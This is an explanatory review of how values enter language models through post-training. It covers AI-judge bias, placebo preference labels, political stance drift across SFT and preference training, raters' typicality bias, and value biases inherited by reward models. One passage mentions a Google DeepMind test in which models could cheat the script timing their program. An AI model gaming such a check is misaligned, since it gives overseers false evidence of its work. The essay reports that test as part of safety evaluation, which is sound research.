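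When the principle leaves a question open, the judge's own bias determines its preference. Suppose the judge compares two answers about war and assigns a 70% probability to the one that rejects all war being better. The reward gap is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At β = 0.1, ideal training multiplies that answer's odds by $(7/3)^{10}$, or nearly 4,800, so a model that began evenly split between the two answers ends up rejecting all war more than 99.9% of the time. This pacifism came from what the judge's training had associated with the good of humanity, not from anyone's decision, and another judge might have favored the other answer under the same principle.

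Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important normative questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model may favour perspectives that are common in its training data, and that this is hard to notice before deployment. Some later work returns to longer lists, such as *C3AI* (2025), which selects 14 principles from a pool of 185. A longer list makes the developer's choices more explicit, although a judge still has to interpret each principle.

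A broad principle is therefore a poor control for rewards that carry no information, because an AI judge applies its leaning to every comparison, while random rewards have no average direction. If the judge and the trained model come from the same base model, a value in the finished assistant may have entered through both the answers and the labels.

### What a placebo could show about values

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend training with spurious rewards as a routine control for claims about reasoning. The same control would suit claims about values. Researchers would collect pairs of answers to questions about war, pick the preferred answer in each pair by coin flip, and measure the model's stance before and after training as usual on these pairs.

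Random labels behave differently from random rewards, however. In DPO, let $m$ be the gap in implicit reward between two answers and $\sigma$ the function that turns such a gap into a predicted preference. With coin-flip labels, the average loss for the pair is

$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(m) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. The ideal result is the reference model, unchanged. But a real dataset usually labels each pair only once, so the model can memorise the coin flips and drift in whatever direction they happened to favour.

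RLHF can make the drift worse. A reward model trained on coin flips will score some answers higher than others by accident, and those differences stay fixed throughout the reinforcement learning. If it scores pacifist answers 0.2 higher, ideal training at β = 0.1 multiplies their odds by about 7.4. A model that rejected all war 60% of the time would then do so 92% of the time. If it scored them 0.2 lower, the figure would be 17%. One placebo run could therefore be mistaken for a major discovery about the base model's values. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many sets of coin flips and look for a shift that recurs.

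Suppose training on placebo labels usually moved the model from 60% pacifist answers to about 90%, and training on real labels brought it to 92%. The rise to 90% would not depend on the raters' preferences, but it would reflect both the base model's leaning and the algorithm that strengthened it. If another algorithm left the model at 60% with the same placebo, the same leaning would have produced a different assistant. The figures also would not show that the raters were indifferent, because raters who strongly favoured pacifism might also have brought the model to 92%.

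If the placebo changed nothing, the conclusion would be similarly limited. The base model might still lean towards pacifism, and the chosen algorithm might preserve that leaning. Mao and colleagues' random-token experiment suggests that the prompts matter too, since the updates can't strengthen a leaning that the prompts don't bring out.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a study that trains a model on random preference labels and then measures its values. Shao and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, so their results can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in RLHF. The nearest result on values is from Dierking and colleagues' RLHF run with labels split 55/45, though those labels slightly favoured one side. A full study would include shuffled labels as one of several conditions.

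## Political stances tracked through post-training

A preference label carries information about a value only when the two answers differ on that value. Bhatia and colleagues checked how often the answers in public preference datasets differ this way, and tracked models' political stances from the base model to the end of preference training. They conclude that SFT sets most of a model's stances and preference training on the usual datasets rarely changes them.

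### Measuring a stance

The researchers drew 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The models wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Averaging the judgements gives each stance a share, and the three shares add up to one. The *drift* of a stance is the change in its share between two stages of training. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label to 93% of 25,000 answers, so the results probably don't depend much on the choice of judge.

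With 50 questions per topic and five answers per question, a share near one half has a margin of error between 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on how similar the answers to each question are. A 3-point drift on one topic could easily be chance, but a 30-point drift is very unlikely to be.

Some of the topics are also hard to interpret. It's less clear what it means to support "elections and politics" or "family and relationship values" than to support immigration. For questions about race, GPT-4o classified whether an answer supported "racism". In one later experiment, training a model to prefer answers that opposed racism raised the share classed as *supporting* it by 18 points, probably because GPT-4o counted some answers in favour of racial equality as "support".

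### How SFT moved the stances

Bhatia and colleagues started from Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote, starting from 175 human examples. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach political opinions. These are the changes in Llama 3 3B, in percentage points:

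| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −30 | +73 | −43 | +15 | +10 | −25 |
| Immigration | −12 | +38 | −26 | +15 | +1 | −15 |
| Climate action | −3 | +25 | −21 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Death penalty | −17 | +48 | −31 | −7 | +4 | +4 |
| Average of all 11 | −17 | +41 | −24 | +8 | +2 | −10 |

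The datasets lean in the same directions as the models trained on them. The researchers classified 72.3% of WildChat's training answers as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive. Both versions began as the same base model, so the difference between them must come from the SFT. The opinions in the data may not be the only cause, though, since WildChat had more than five times as many examples.

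With WildChat, the drift towards neutral answers on immigration was complete about 9% of the way through training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 updates out of roughly 6,000, so this was about the first checkpoint available, and the change may have happened even sooner.

The claim that SFT establishes a model's values fits WildChat much better than Alpaca. After Alpaca, no stance on the death penalty had moved by more than 7 points, so the tuned model's stances on it could mostly have been the base model's. Perhaps the base model already resembled Alpaca, or perhaps the dataset was too small to change much, but we can't tell which from the averages.

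SFT is hard to treat as a separate source of values when the training answers came from a model that was itself tuned. WildChat's answers came from a chat model that OpenAI had tuned, and text-davinci-003 had been through RLHF. When a model trained on WildChat writes that as an AI it has no personal opinions, it is imitating a habit of an earlier assistant, and OpenAI's raters may have rewarded that habit. A value learned through SFT can therefore come from preference labels collected for an earlier model.

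### Standard preference data

The next stage used PPO, DPO and a third algorithm, SimPO (simple preference optimisation). Like DPO, SimPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, but it has no reference model. It scores each answer by its average log probability per token, and for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l) - \gamma \right),$$

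where $|y|$ is an answer's length and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. Here β only scales the scores.

Bhatia and colleagues applied all three to UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs whose answers are rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They describe the result as minimal to no drift, and report similar results with a second dataset, HH-RLHF. The following table compares their UltraFeedback results for Llama 3 3B with the effect of the earlier SFT on WildChat. It shows percentage-point changes in the share of neutral answers.

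| Topic | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +73 | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | +38 | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate action | +25 | −18 | −10 | −24 |

"Minimal" is a reasonable description for abortion, where preference training left most of the new neutrality in place. It is wrong for climate action, where SimPO removed nearly all the neutrality that SFT had added and raised support by 27 points. Over both stages, neutral answers returned to about their base-model level, while 24 points moved from opposition to support. Comparing only the first and last models would miss the neutral phase in between.

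The researchers write that DPO caused slightly more change than the other two methods, but in these figures SimPO caused the largest drift on both immigration and climate action. With PPO and SimPO, supportive answers replaced the lost neutral ones, while with DPO the replacements on immigration and climate action were mostly opposing answers. All three methods used the same preference pairs, so the raters' politics alone can't explain these drifts.

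### The value gap

To explain why the drifts were mostly small, Bhatia and colleagues examined the *value gap*, the difference in expressed values between the preferred and the rejected answer. They estimated each answer's probabilities of being supportive, neutral and opposing, and measured the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. The distance is zero if both answers take the same stance, even if their styles differ. If one certainly supports immigration and the other certainly opposes it, the distance is √2, or about 1.41. Most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had a very small distance, and many differed only in style or tone.

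This is a good reason to expect little drift, but not a guarantee. If only 2% of UltraFeedback's pairs contrasted two stances, that would still be about 1,200 pairs. Dierking and colleagues needed no more than 254 questions to push a model almost completely to one side of a cultural contrast, though they trained it on nothing else. A model's stance may also change because raters like a style. If they prefer direct answers to evasive ones, neutral answers on topics such as immigration will become rarer even if no rater has considered those topics.

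The direction of the gaps matters as well as their size. A dataset in which half the pairs favour open borders and half favour closed ones would have a large average gap but might produce no drift. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of how values change during post-training, running DPO on a version of Olmo 3 with a set of helpfulness comparisons made the model express fewer safety-related values. The effect grew when only the half of the pairs that pushed in that direction were kept, which suggests that the other half had been partly offsetting it.

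### Pairs with opposite stances

Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset with a large gap between the stances of the paired answers. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer that supported a given value and one that opposed it. For a prompt about how to fight climate change, one answer listed strategies and the other warned of lost jobs. In one condition they always labeled the supportive answer as preferred, and in the other they swapped the labels.

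The appendix gives the drifts for each topic. Averaged over all 11, the stance that the labels favoured gained this many percentage points:

| Starting model | Labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Opposition | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B after WildChat | Support | −2 | 44 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B after WildChat | Opposition | 1 | 23 | 0 |
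| A small model after Alpaca | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| A small model after Alpaca | Opposition | 36 | 27 | 2 |

Preference training can evidently shift political stances substantially when the paired responses take different stances. The weak effect of UltraFeedback on abortion stances therefore has more to do with that dataset than with preference training in general.

The researchers' account of the individual algorithms is less reliable. They write that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours, but only partly shifts the model towards one it rarely expresses. Their example is immigration in Llama 3 3B, where support rose by 53 points when the preference labels favoured it. For the opposite labels, the main text also gives a rise in support, of 46 points, which would mean that training against immigration made the model more supportive. According to the appendix, opposition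 rose by 46 points and support fell by 6, so the main text evidently has "support" where it should have "opposition".

Opposition gained more than 50 points on five of the 11 topics, including 90 on abortion, so it must have become the majority stance on those five. The main text's claim that the opposing stance didn't become dominant therefore can't be true of every topic. The averages fit that claim for Qwen3 after WildChat, but DPO moved Llama 3 slightly further towards opposition than towards support.

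Where the pattern holds, explaining it may not require any special property of DPO. Suppose the labels multiply the odds of the favoured stance by ten. A stance that starts at 40% rises to 87%, and one that starts at 5% rises to 34%. The first change looks like amplification and the second like a partial shift, although the labels had the same effect on the odds.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that DPO's training signal is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. But DPO weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, however unlikely the preferred answer is.

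### Does the KL penalty preserve the stances?

The researchers say the KL penalty kept the PPO model near its SFT stances, and they found larger drifts when they weakened it. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation. They used a weight (β) of 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. The two methods have the same optimum for a given reward and β, so the lower weight should have let PPO drift further than DPO, unless PPO's rewards were on a smaller scale. SimPO doesn't use the SFT model as a reference at all, yet it drifted much less than DPO on the synthetic pairs.

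The model trained on Alpaca is the most awkward case, since PPO moved its average stance across topics 36 points towards opposition, further than DPO did. This may be because PPO can reward only answers that the model writes. Before PPO, a model trained on Alpaca takes sides more readily than one trained on WildChat, which often declines to and so gives PPO few opposing answers to reinforce. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

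The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. Researchers normally choose a different rate for each method, so this isn't a mistake, but part of the apparent difference between the algorithms may come from how much each run changed the model. The learning rate can't explain the whole difference, since SimPO, with the lower rate, shifted Llama 3 more than DPO did on two of the three UltraFeedback topics.

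Bhatia and colleagues also write that a smaller β in DPO reduces drift by keeping the model closer to its reference. The standard formula implies the opposite because it divides the reward by β, and they describe β in PPO in the usual way, with a smaller β allowing more drift. They tested the claim on one model and three topics, tracking the share of supporting answers. A short training run could conceivably produce their result, because β also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so a small β can make the early steps small. But the optimisers that most developers use largely cancel the effect of the gradient's overall size. Without a fuller test, it is safer to rely on the formula.

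### Larger models and real pipelines

These experiments used small models and public data, but *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, gives some evidence that SFT matters as much in a commercial assistant. The company's interpretability team trained the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT mixture, then compared the results with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

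The tests covered moral dilemmas for an AI, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. In another test, the models had to speed up a program and could cheat the script that timed it. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only and production models behaved remarkably alike across these tests, which the researchers had not expected. They warn against generalising to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

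In the comparison, most of these properties appear before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, and the researchers credit the two together. One reader of the Google DeepMind post asked how the models had scored after pretraining alone, which is the information needed to separate them. Another suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. That fits the value gap, since a training stage should barely change a trait if its rewards hardly vary with that trait.

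A follow-up from the same team, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, makes it less clear that the SFT examples are the source. If they teach an unwanted trait, removing the ones that display it should help, but the team reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. Confusion about the date, one of the traits they study, might come from pretraining, or the remaining examples might still teach it indirectly. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* offers some support for the second explanation. Its researchers predicted how a dataset would change a model's values, and using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions. They suspect that the values were spread throughout the dataset, in which case the model would still learn them mostly intact after the most blatant examples were removed.

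The same study also found that preference training can change a model's values. The researchers tested Olmo 3 7B at each stage with 43,960 requests, each of which set two of 265 values against each other, and ranked the values by how often the model favored them. The ranking changed most during Instruct's SFT and DPO. It changed less during the earlier Think SFT, and least during reinforcement learning, where rewards depended only on things like correct answers. Safety-related values rose during Instruct's SFT, then fell during DPO. The DPO stage used the preference data from Olmo's actual training, so not all preference data has a small value gap.

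The pattern across stages also differs from the one Karouzos and colleagues found, where Think's SFT removed more variety than any other stage. A model can lose much of its variety while its ranking of values changes relatively little, and that ranking can still change a lot later.

### Whose prior survives

In most RLHF and DPO runs, the reference model is the model after SFT, so the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the SFT model rather than the base model. Suppose one base model rejects all war 60% of the time and another does so 2% of the time, and that SFT brings both to 10%. If the responses in each preference pair never differ in their stance on war, preference training then leaves both models at about 10%. A researcher who compared the models only before and after preference training would find a stable value and might think it was deeply rooted in the base models, even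 though SFT had greatly lowered the rate in one and raised it in the other.

The stability would also reveal very little about the raters. They may all have been pacifists, but they were never shown a pair of responses where pacifism would have affected their choice.

SFT does not always replace the base model's stance. The stance on the death penalty, for example, was almost unchanged after SFT on Alpaca. Finding out whether SFT changed a stance requires measuring the base model too, and that is the least reliable measurement in the sequence.

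### Reading a stance from a base model

A base model isn't trained to answer questions, so Bhatia and colleagues added the cue "Response:" to get an answer. The cue also affects who seems to be speaking. When asked whether schools should teach children about different gender identities, the base version of Llama 3 8B began with "Yes, of course", gave its reasons, and ended by asking readers to comment below. It was evidently continuing a blog post. When asked about stopping immigration, the base version of Qwen3 4B wrote a paragraph in favour of inclusive policies that could have come from a post-trained assistant.

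Both answers count as stances of a base model, but one is a blogger's and the other comes from something like a chatbot. Another cue might have produced an angry letter-writer instead of the blogger. Suppose that "Response:" produces bloggers 70% of the time and officials 30% of the time, and that 80% of the bloggers and 40% of the officials support immigration. The base model then scores 68% for support. If "Letter to the editor:" produces 20% bloggers and 80% officials, it scores 48%. An SFT model that scores 58% has become less supportive compared with the first score and more supportive compared with the second.

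The neutral label can also cover different behaviors. GPT-4o was instructed to apply it to any answer that weighed both sides or avoided taking a stance, so a balanced essay, a refusal and an irrelevant ramble could all receive it. Base models are more likely to ramble, and models trained on WildChat are more likely to refuse. The share of neutral answers could therefore stay constant even if the model's behavior changed completely.

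Refusals also distort other measures of values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that many commercial models' rankings of values correlated strongly with how often the answers expressing each value were refusals. A model could appear to care about intellectual property because it refused a request. The researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, but safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together.

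Even a clear, relevant answer may not reveal a stable preference. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) compared the values that five models expressed in short and long answers and found only a weak correlation. Alignment training improved consistency only modestly. Answer length especially complicates comparisons with a base model, which may write one line or continue past its answer into the next reader's comment.

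## Raters and reward models that share the base model's leanings

The formula for ideal RLHF has one factor from the reference model and another from the reward. We can safely read these as what came from the model and what people wanted only if the reward doesn't depend on the base model, and it probably often does. Raters may like an answer because it sounds familiar, and base models give high probability to the same familiar text. Developers also build the reward model from a language model, which has its own leanings before it learns anything from raters.

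### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the raters' taste for familiar text *typicality bias*. They base the idea on psychology, where experiments have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to read. As a measure of familiarity they use the log of the probability that a base model gives to an answer, and they write the reward as

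$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

The KL penalty gives the reference probability an exponent of 1, and the raters add α/β to it. For any positive α, the total exponent is greater than 1, so the trained model exaggerates the reference model's existing leanings.

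In the earlier example, the adviser has 60%, the pacifist 30% and the general 10%. We'll assume that raters think their answers are equally good. Without typicality bias, training would not change these probabilities. With typicality bias, if α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so after rescaling the adviser has 78%, the pacifist 20% and the general 2%.

The implicit reward calculated from the two models would then be 0.18 higher for the adviser than for the general. That gap corresponds to 54% of raters choosing the adviser, which matches how often they chose him in this example. But they chose him because he sounded familiar, so the figure doesn't measure their views on war.

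The formula uses the same model as the standard of familiarity and as the reference model for the KL penalty, but in practice the two may differ. Raters' sense of what is familiar presumably comes from years of reading and doesn't change when a developer runs SFT, so it may match the base model more closely than the SFT model. The solution is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$. Suppose the base model's answers reject all war 60% of the time and SFT cuts this to 10%. With α and β both at 0.1, preference training raises it to 14% because the raters favor familiar text, even though they have no preference between the two views themselves.

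### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted a model that predicts which answer was rated more helpful from the difference in average log probability per token under a base model. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. For Llama, an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower values, between 0.46 and 0.49.

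These numbers can't go straight into the exponent. The formula needs the log probability of the whole answer, and the regression used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The choice of units matters a great deal for the three characters:

| Calculation | Power | Adviser | Pacifist | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typicality bias | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
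| 100-token answers, β = 0.1 | 1.06 | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| 100-token answers, β = 0.01 | 1.57 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| α = 0.57 put directly into the formula, β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 99% | 1% | almost 0% |

The near-total collapse in the last row results from a mismatch of units. After the units are converted, the estimated bias has little effect on these three answers unless β is small. It has more effect when answers differ a lot in typicality. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.2 in average log probability per token, raters give the more typical one a bonus of 0.114. That bonus multiplies its odds by about 3 at β = 0.1 and by almost 90,000 at β = 0.01.

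The estimate may also be too high, because equally correct answers can differ in other ways. A clear, well-organised answer might be both easier for a base model to predict and more helpful. Length could also affect the result, and the regression that Zhang and colleagues describe has no term for it.

They also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one under the base model in 54% to 62% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This check doesn't control for quality, and in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the rater was GPT-4. So the bias toward more probable answers looks fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

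### AI judges and predictable stories

An AI judge could have the same bias more strongly. Post-training makes a model write more predictable text, and it might also teach the model to favor such text when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each training stage wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers determined the judge's choice from the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B", a method that works even for a base model.

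Training made the models' stories more predictable, as expected. Measured with the other family's base model, the stories' surprisal per token fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr. Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, though, the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

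The judges' leanings were weak to begin with. For each unit of difference in average log probability per token between two stories, OLMo-2's base judge became about 6 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable one. The estimate of 0.57 for the human raters would mean about 14 percentage points when the choice is close to even. Zephyr's judges leaned slightly toward the less predictable story, if at all. Nik Khah and Bahreini held length constant, which may explain part of the difference. People may also want more surprise from a story than from an answer to a practical question.

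Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared. When asked which text was more *creative*, one of them preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. An AI judge can therefore make large errors that have little to do with typicality.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but their measurements suggest that it can't be the main cause in every model. They measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open family of models built on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss happened before any preference training. The raters' tastes might have influenced the SFT examples indirectly, but the formula doesn't include that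 effect.

Verbalized Sampling, a proposed remedy for mode collapse, needs no training. The user asks for five answers, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them from the full distribution or from its tails. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a list, which can include different jokes.

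In one test, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same joke each time. With Verbalized Sampling, it told five different jokes. The method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. After DPO, Tulu 3 kept 66.8% of the base model's variety with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 23.8% with direct requests.

The probabilities may not be the part that helps. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, on a scale from 1 to 4, and included a plain request for a list:

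| Task | One answer at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did no better than asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which may be enough to produce variety.

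The stated probabilities would be useful for studying values if they matched the base model's. In one encouraging result, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for naming each US state came close to how often the states appear in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a list with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution, but the proof assumes that the model states the right probabilities. If a tuned model wrote that 30% of answers would reject all war, it might be recalling opinion polls. The figure would still be the tuned model's output, and checking it would require sampling the base model.

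The method does show that tuned models can still produce much of the variety missing from their default answers. In another experiment, models played people asked by a stranger to donate to a children's charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the spread of simulated donations closer to that of real donations, and GPT-4.1 with this prompt did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the actual conversations.

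### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Raters' tastes reach the language model through the reward model, which isn't neutral either. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, modified to output a single score instead of next-token probabilities. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much the original language model still influences the scores.

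Their method, exhaustive token search, gives a reward model a question that invites a one-word answer, has it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and ranks the results. Because the search covers every token without sampling, it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Christian and several of the same colleagues introduced the method a year earlier in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. In that study, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much reward models' rankings differed. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love". Another, which the same developer built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data, gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom".

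The later study examined ten reward models from a public leaderboard, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Christian and colleagues wrote 54 variations of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To turn the word rankings into something like values, they used a dictionary psychologists had compiled for two broad human concerns. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

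When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43, or about 0.4 standard deviations between the averages. If the rankings were normally distributed, a random one from the higher group would be higher than a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

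The questions about the worst thing help check whether a reward model simply gives high scores to certain words. The results for agency and communion passed this check, but some results from a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, did not. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher as answers to both kinds of question, and Llama-based models did the same with words about authority. Scoring "loyalty" highly as both the best and the worst thing in the world shows a preference for the word, which is hard to call a value.

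The ten models are also not fully independent cases, because they came from only five developers, some of whom reused the same data. They differed in size too. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one had more than 8 billion. Separating the base model's effect from these other differences required controlled training, but the researchers first looked for the same split in the language models themselves.

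### The same split before any reward training

They ranked agency and communion nouns by how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give them as answers to the 54 questions. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained showed the same pattern as the reward models. This is the main evidence that the difference dates from pretraining.

They also wanted to compare two language models token by token. The implicit reward formula treats one model as the other's fine-tuned version and gives each token a score of $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities under the two models. The trouble is that this score can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever choose. A junk string that rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-8}$ scores 9.2, while a real answer that rises from 10% to 40% scores only 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore weight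 the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

With this *mixture-weighted log ratio*, the real answer scores 0.35 and the junk string about 0.00000005.

To test the score, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The score ranked all ten above every other word when the prompt had the same format as in training. One other measure did equally well, but they preferred the mixture-weighted version because swapping the two models only changes its sign.

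In a comparison of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the token that most favoured Llama, and "Love" was the token that most favoured Gemma, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The full ranking shows a less clear contrast than those two words do. "Friend" and "Har", presumably the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", were also among the tokens with the largest differences in Llama's favour, and both words are about relationships. Part of the difference on this question may arise because Gemma concentrates on "Love" while Llama spreads its probability over more answers. If so, that part reflects how varied the models' answers are rather than a difference in values.

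### Identical data, different starting models

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start, narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then levelled off without closing. As training on the same labels narrowed the gap, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

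More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, though overcoming it took roughly 100,000 pairs with subsets of a second dataset. The source of the pairs mattered much less than their number.

A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. During training on the 77,000 pairs, its gap with Llama didn't narrow and may have widened, and the gap remained after more than 100,000 pairs from the second dataset. If the labels gradually overwrote the base model's leanings, the gap should have shrunk. Different models may learn different things from the same labels, because a comparison of two long answers doesn't show which feature made one better, and each model's pretraining may lead it to favour a different feature.

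Christian and colleagues also tested two reward models from other researchers, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, and found a large gap between them even though they were trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training included an extra penalty meant to preserve the original language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings. The result shows that a lot of data doesn't guarantee convergence, but because of the penalty, it can't be used to estimate how much data ordinary training would need.

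### Does the difference come from pretraining?

The paper's title attributes the bias to pretraining, but the controlled experiment supports a slightly weaker claim because every reward model in it started from an *instruction-tuned* language model. Google, Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained those models, probably including preference training, so some of what the reward models inherited could have come from earlier raters.

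The split was already present in the pretrained versions' log probabilities, so this is less likely to be the full explanation. But finding the same pattern before and after post-training doesn't show that the earlier pattern caused the later one. Building reward models on the pretrained versions and checking whether the gap is as large would test this directly.

Comparing two base families, or three counting Qwen, also can't show which part of pretraining is the cause, because the families differ in training text, vocabulary and architecture. Tice et al. and Minder et al. could attribute differences to particular documents because they changed only those documents, but nobody has done the same experiment for a reward model.

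Another concern is that developers train reward models on whole answers, so the models' scores for one-word answers can be odd. After training, the highest-scoring token for the Qwen-based model was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word from software licences. The top five for the Llama-based model included "groot" and "LOVE", and the top five for the Gemma-based model were variants of "wonder" and "sonder" along with "possibility". The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" appears in the average rankings of many words but not in these lists. Those averages are more reliable than any single top-scoring token, but they are also further from what a language model would learn to say.

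The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, which is somewhat reassuring. The larger gap in the evidence is that Christian and colleagues didn't train a language model against any of these reward models. They expect the bias to reach the finished assistant, and the RLHF formula gives good reason to think so, but the size of the effect on paragraphs of ordinary advice is unknown.

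### Honesty and kindness during preference training

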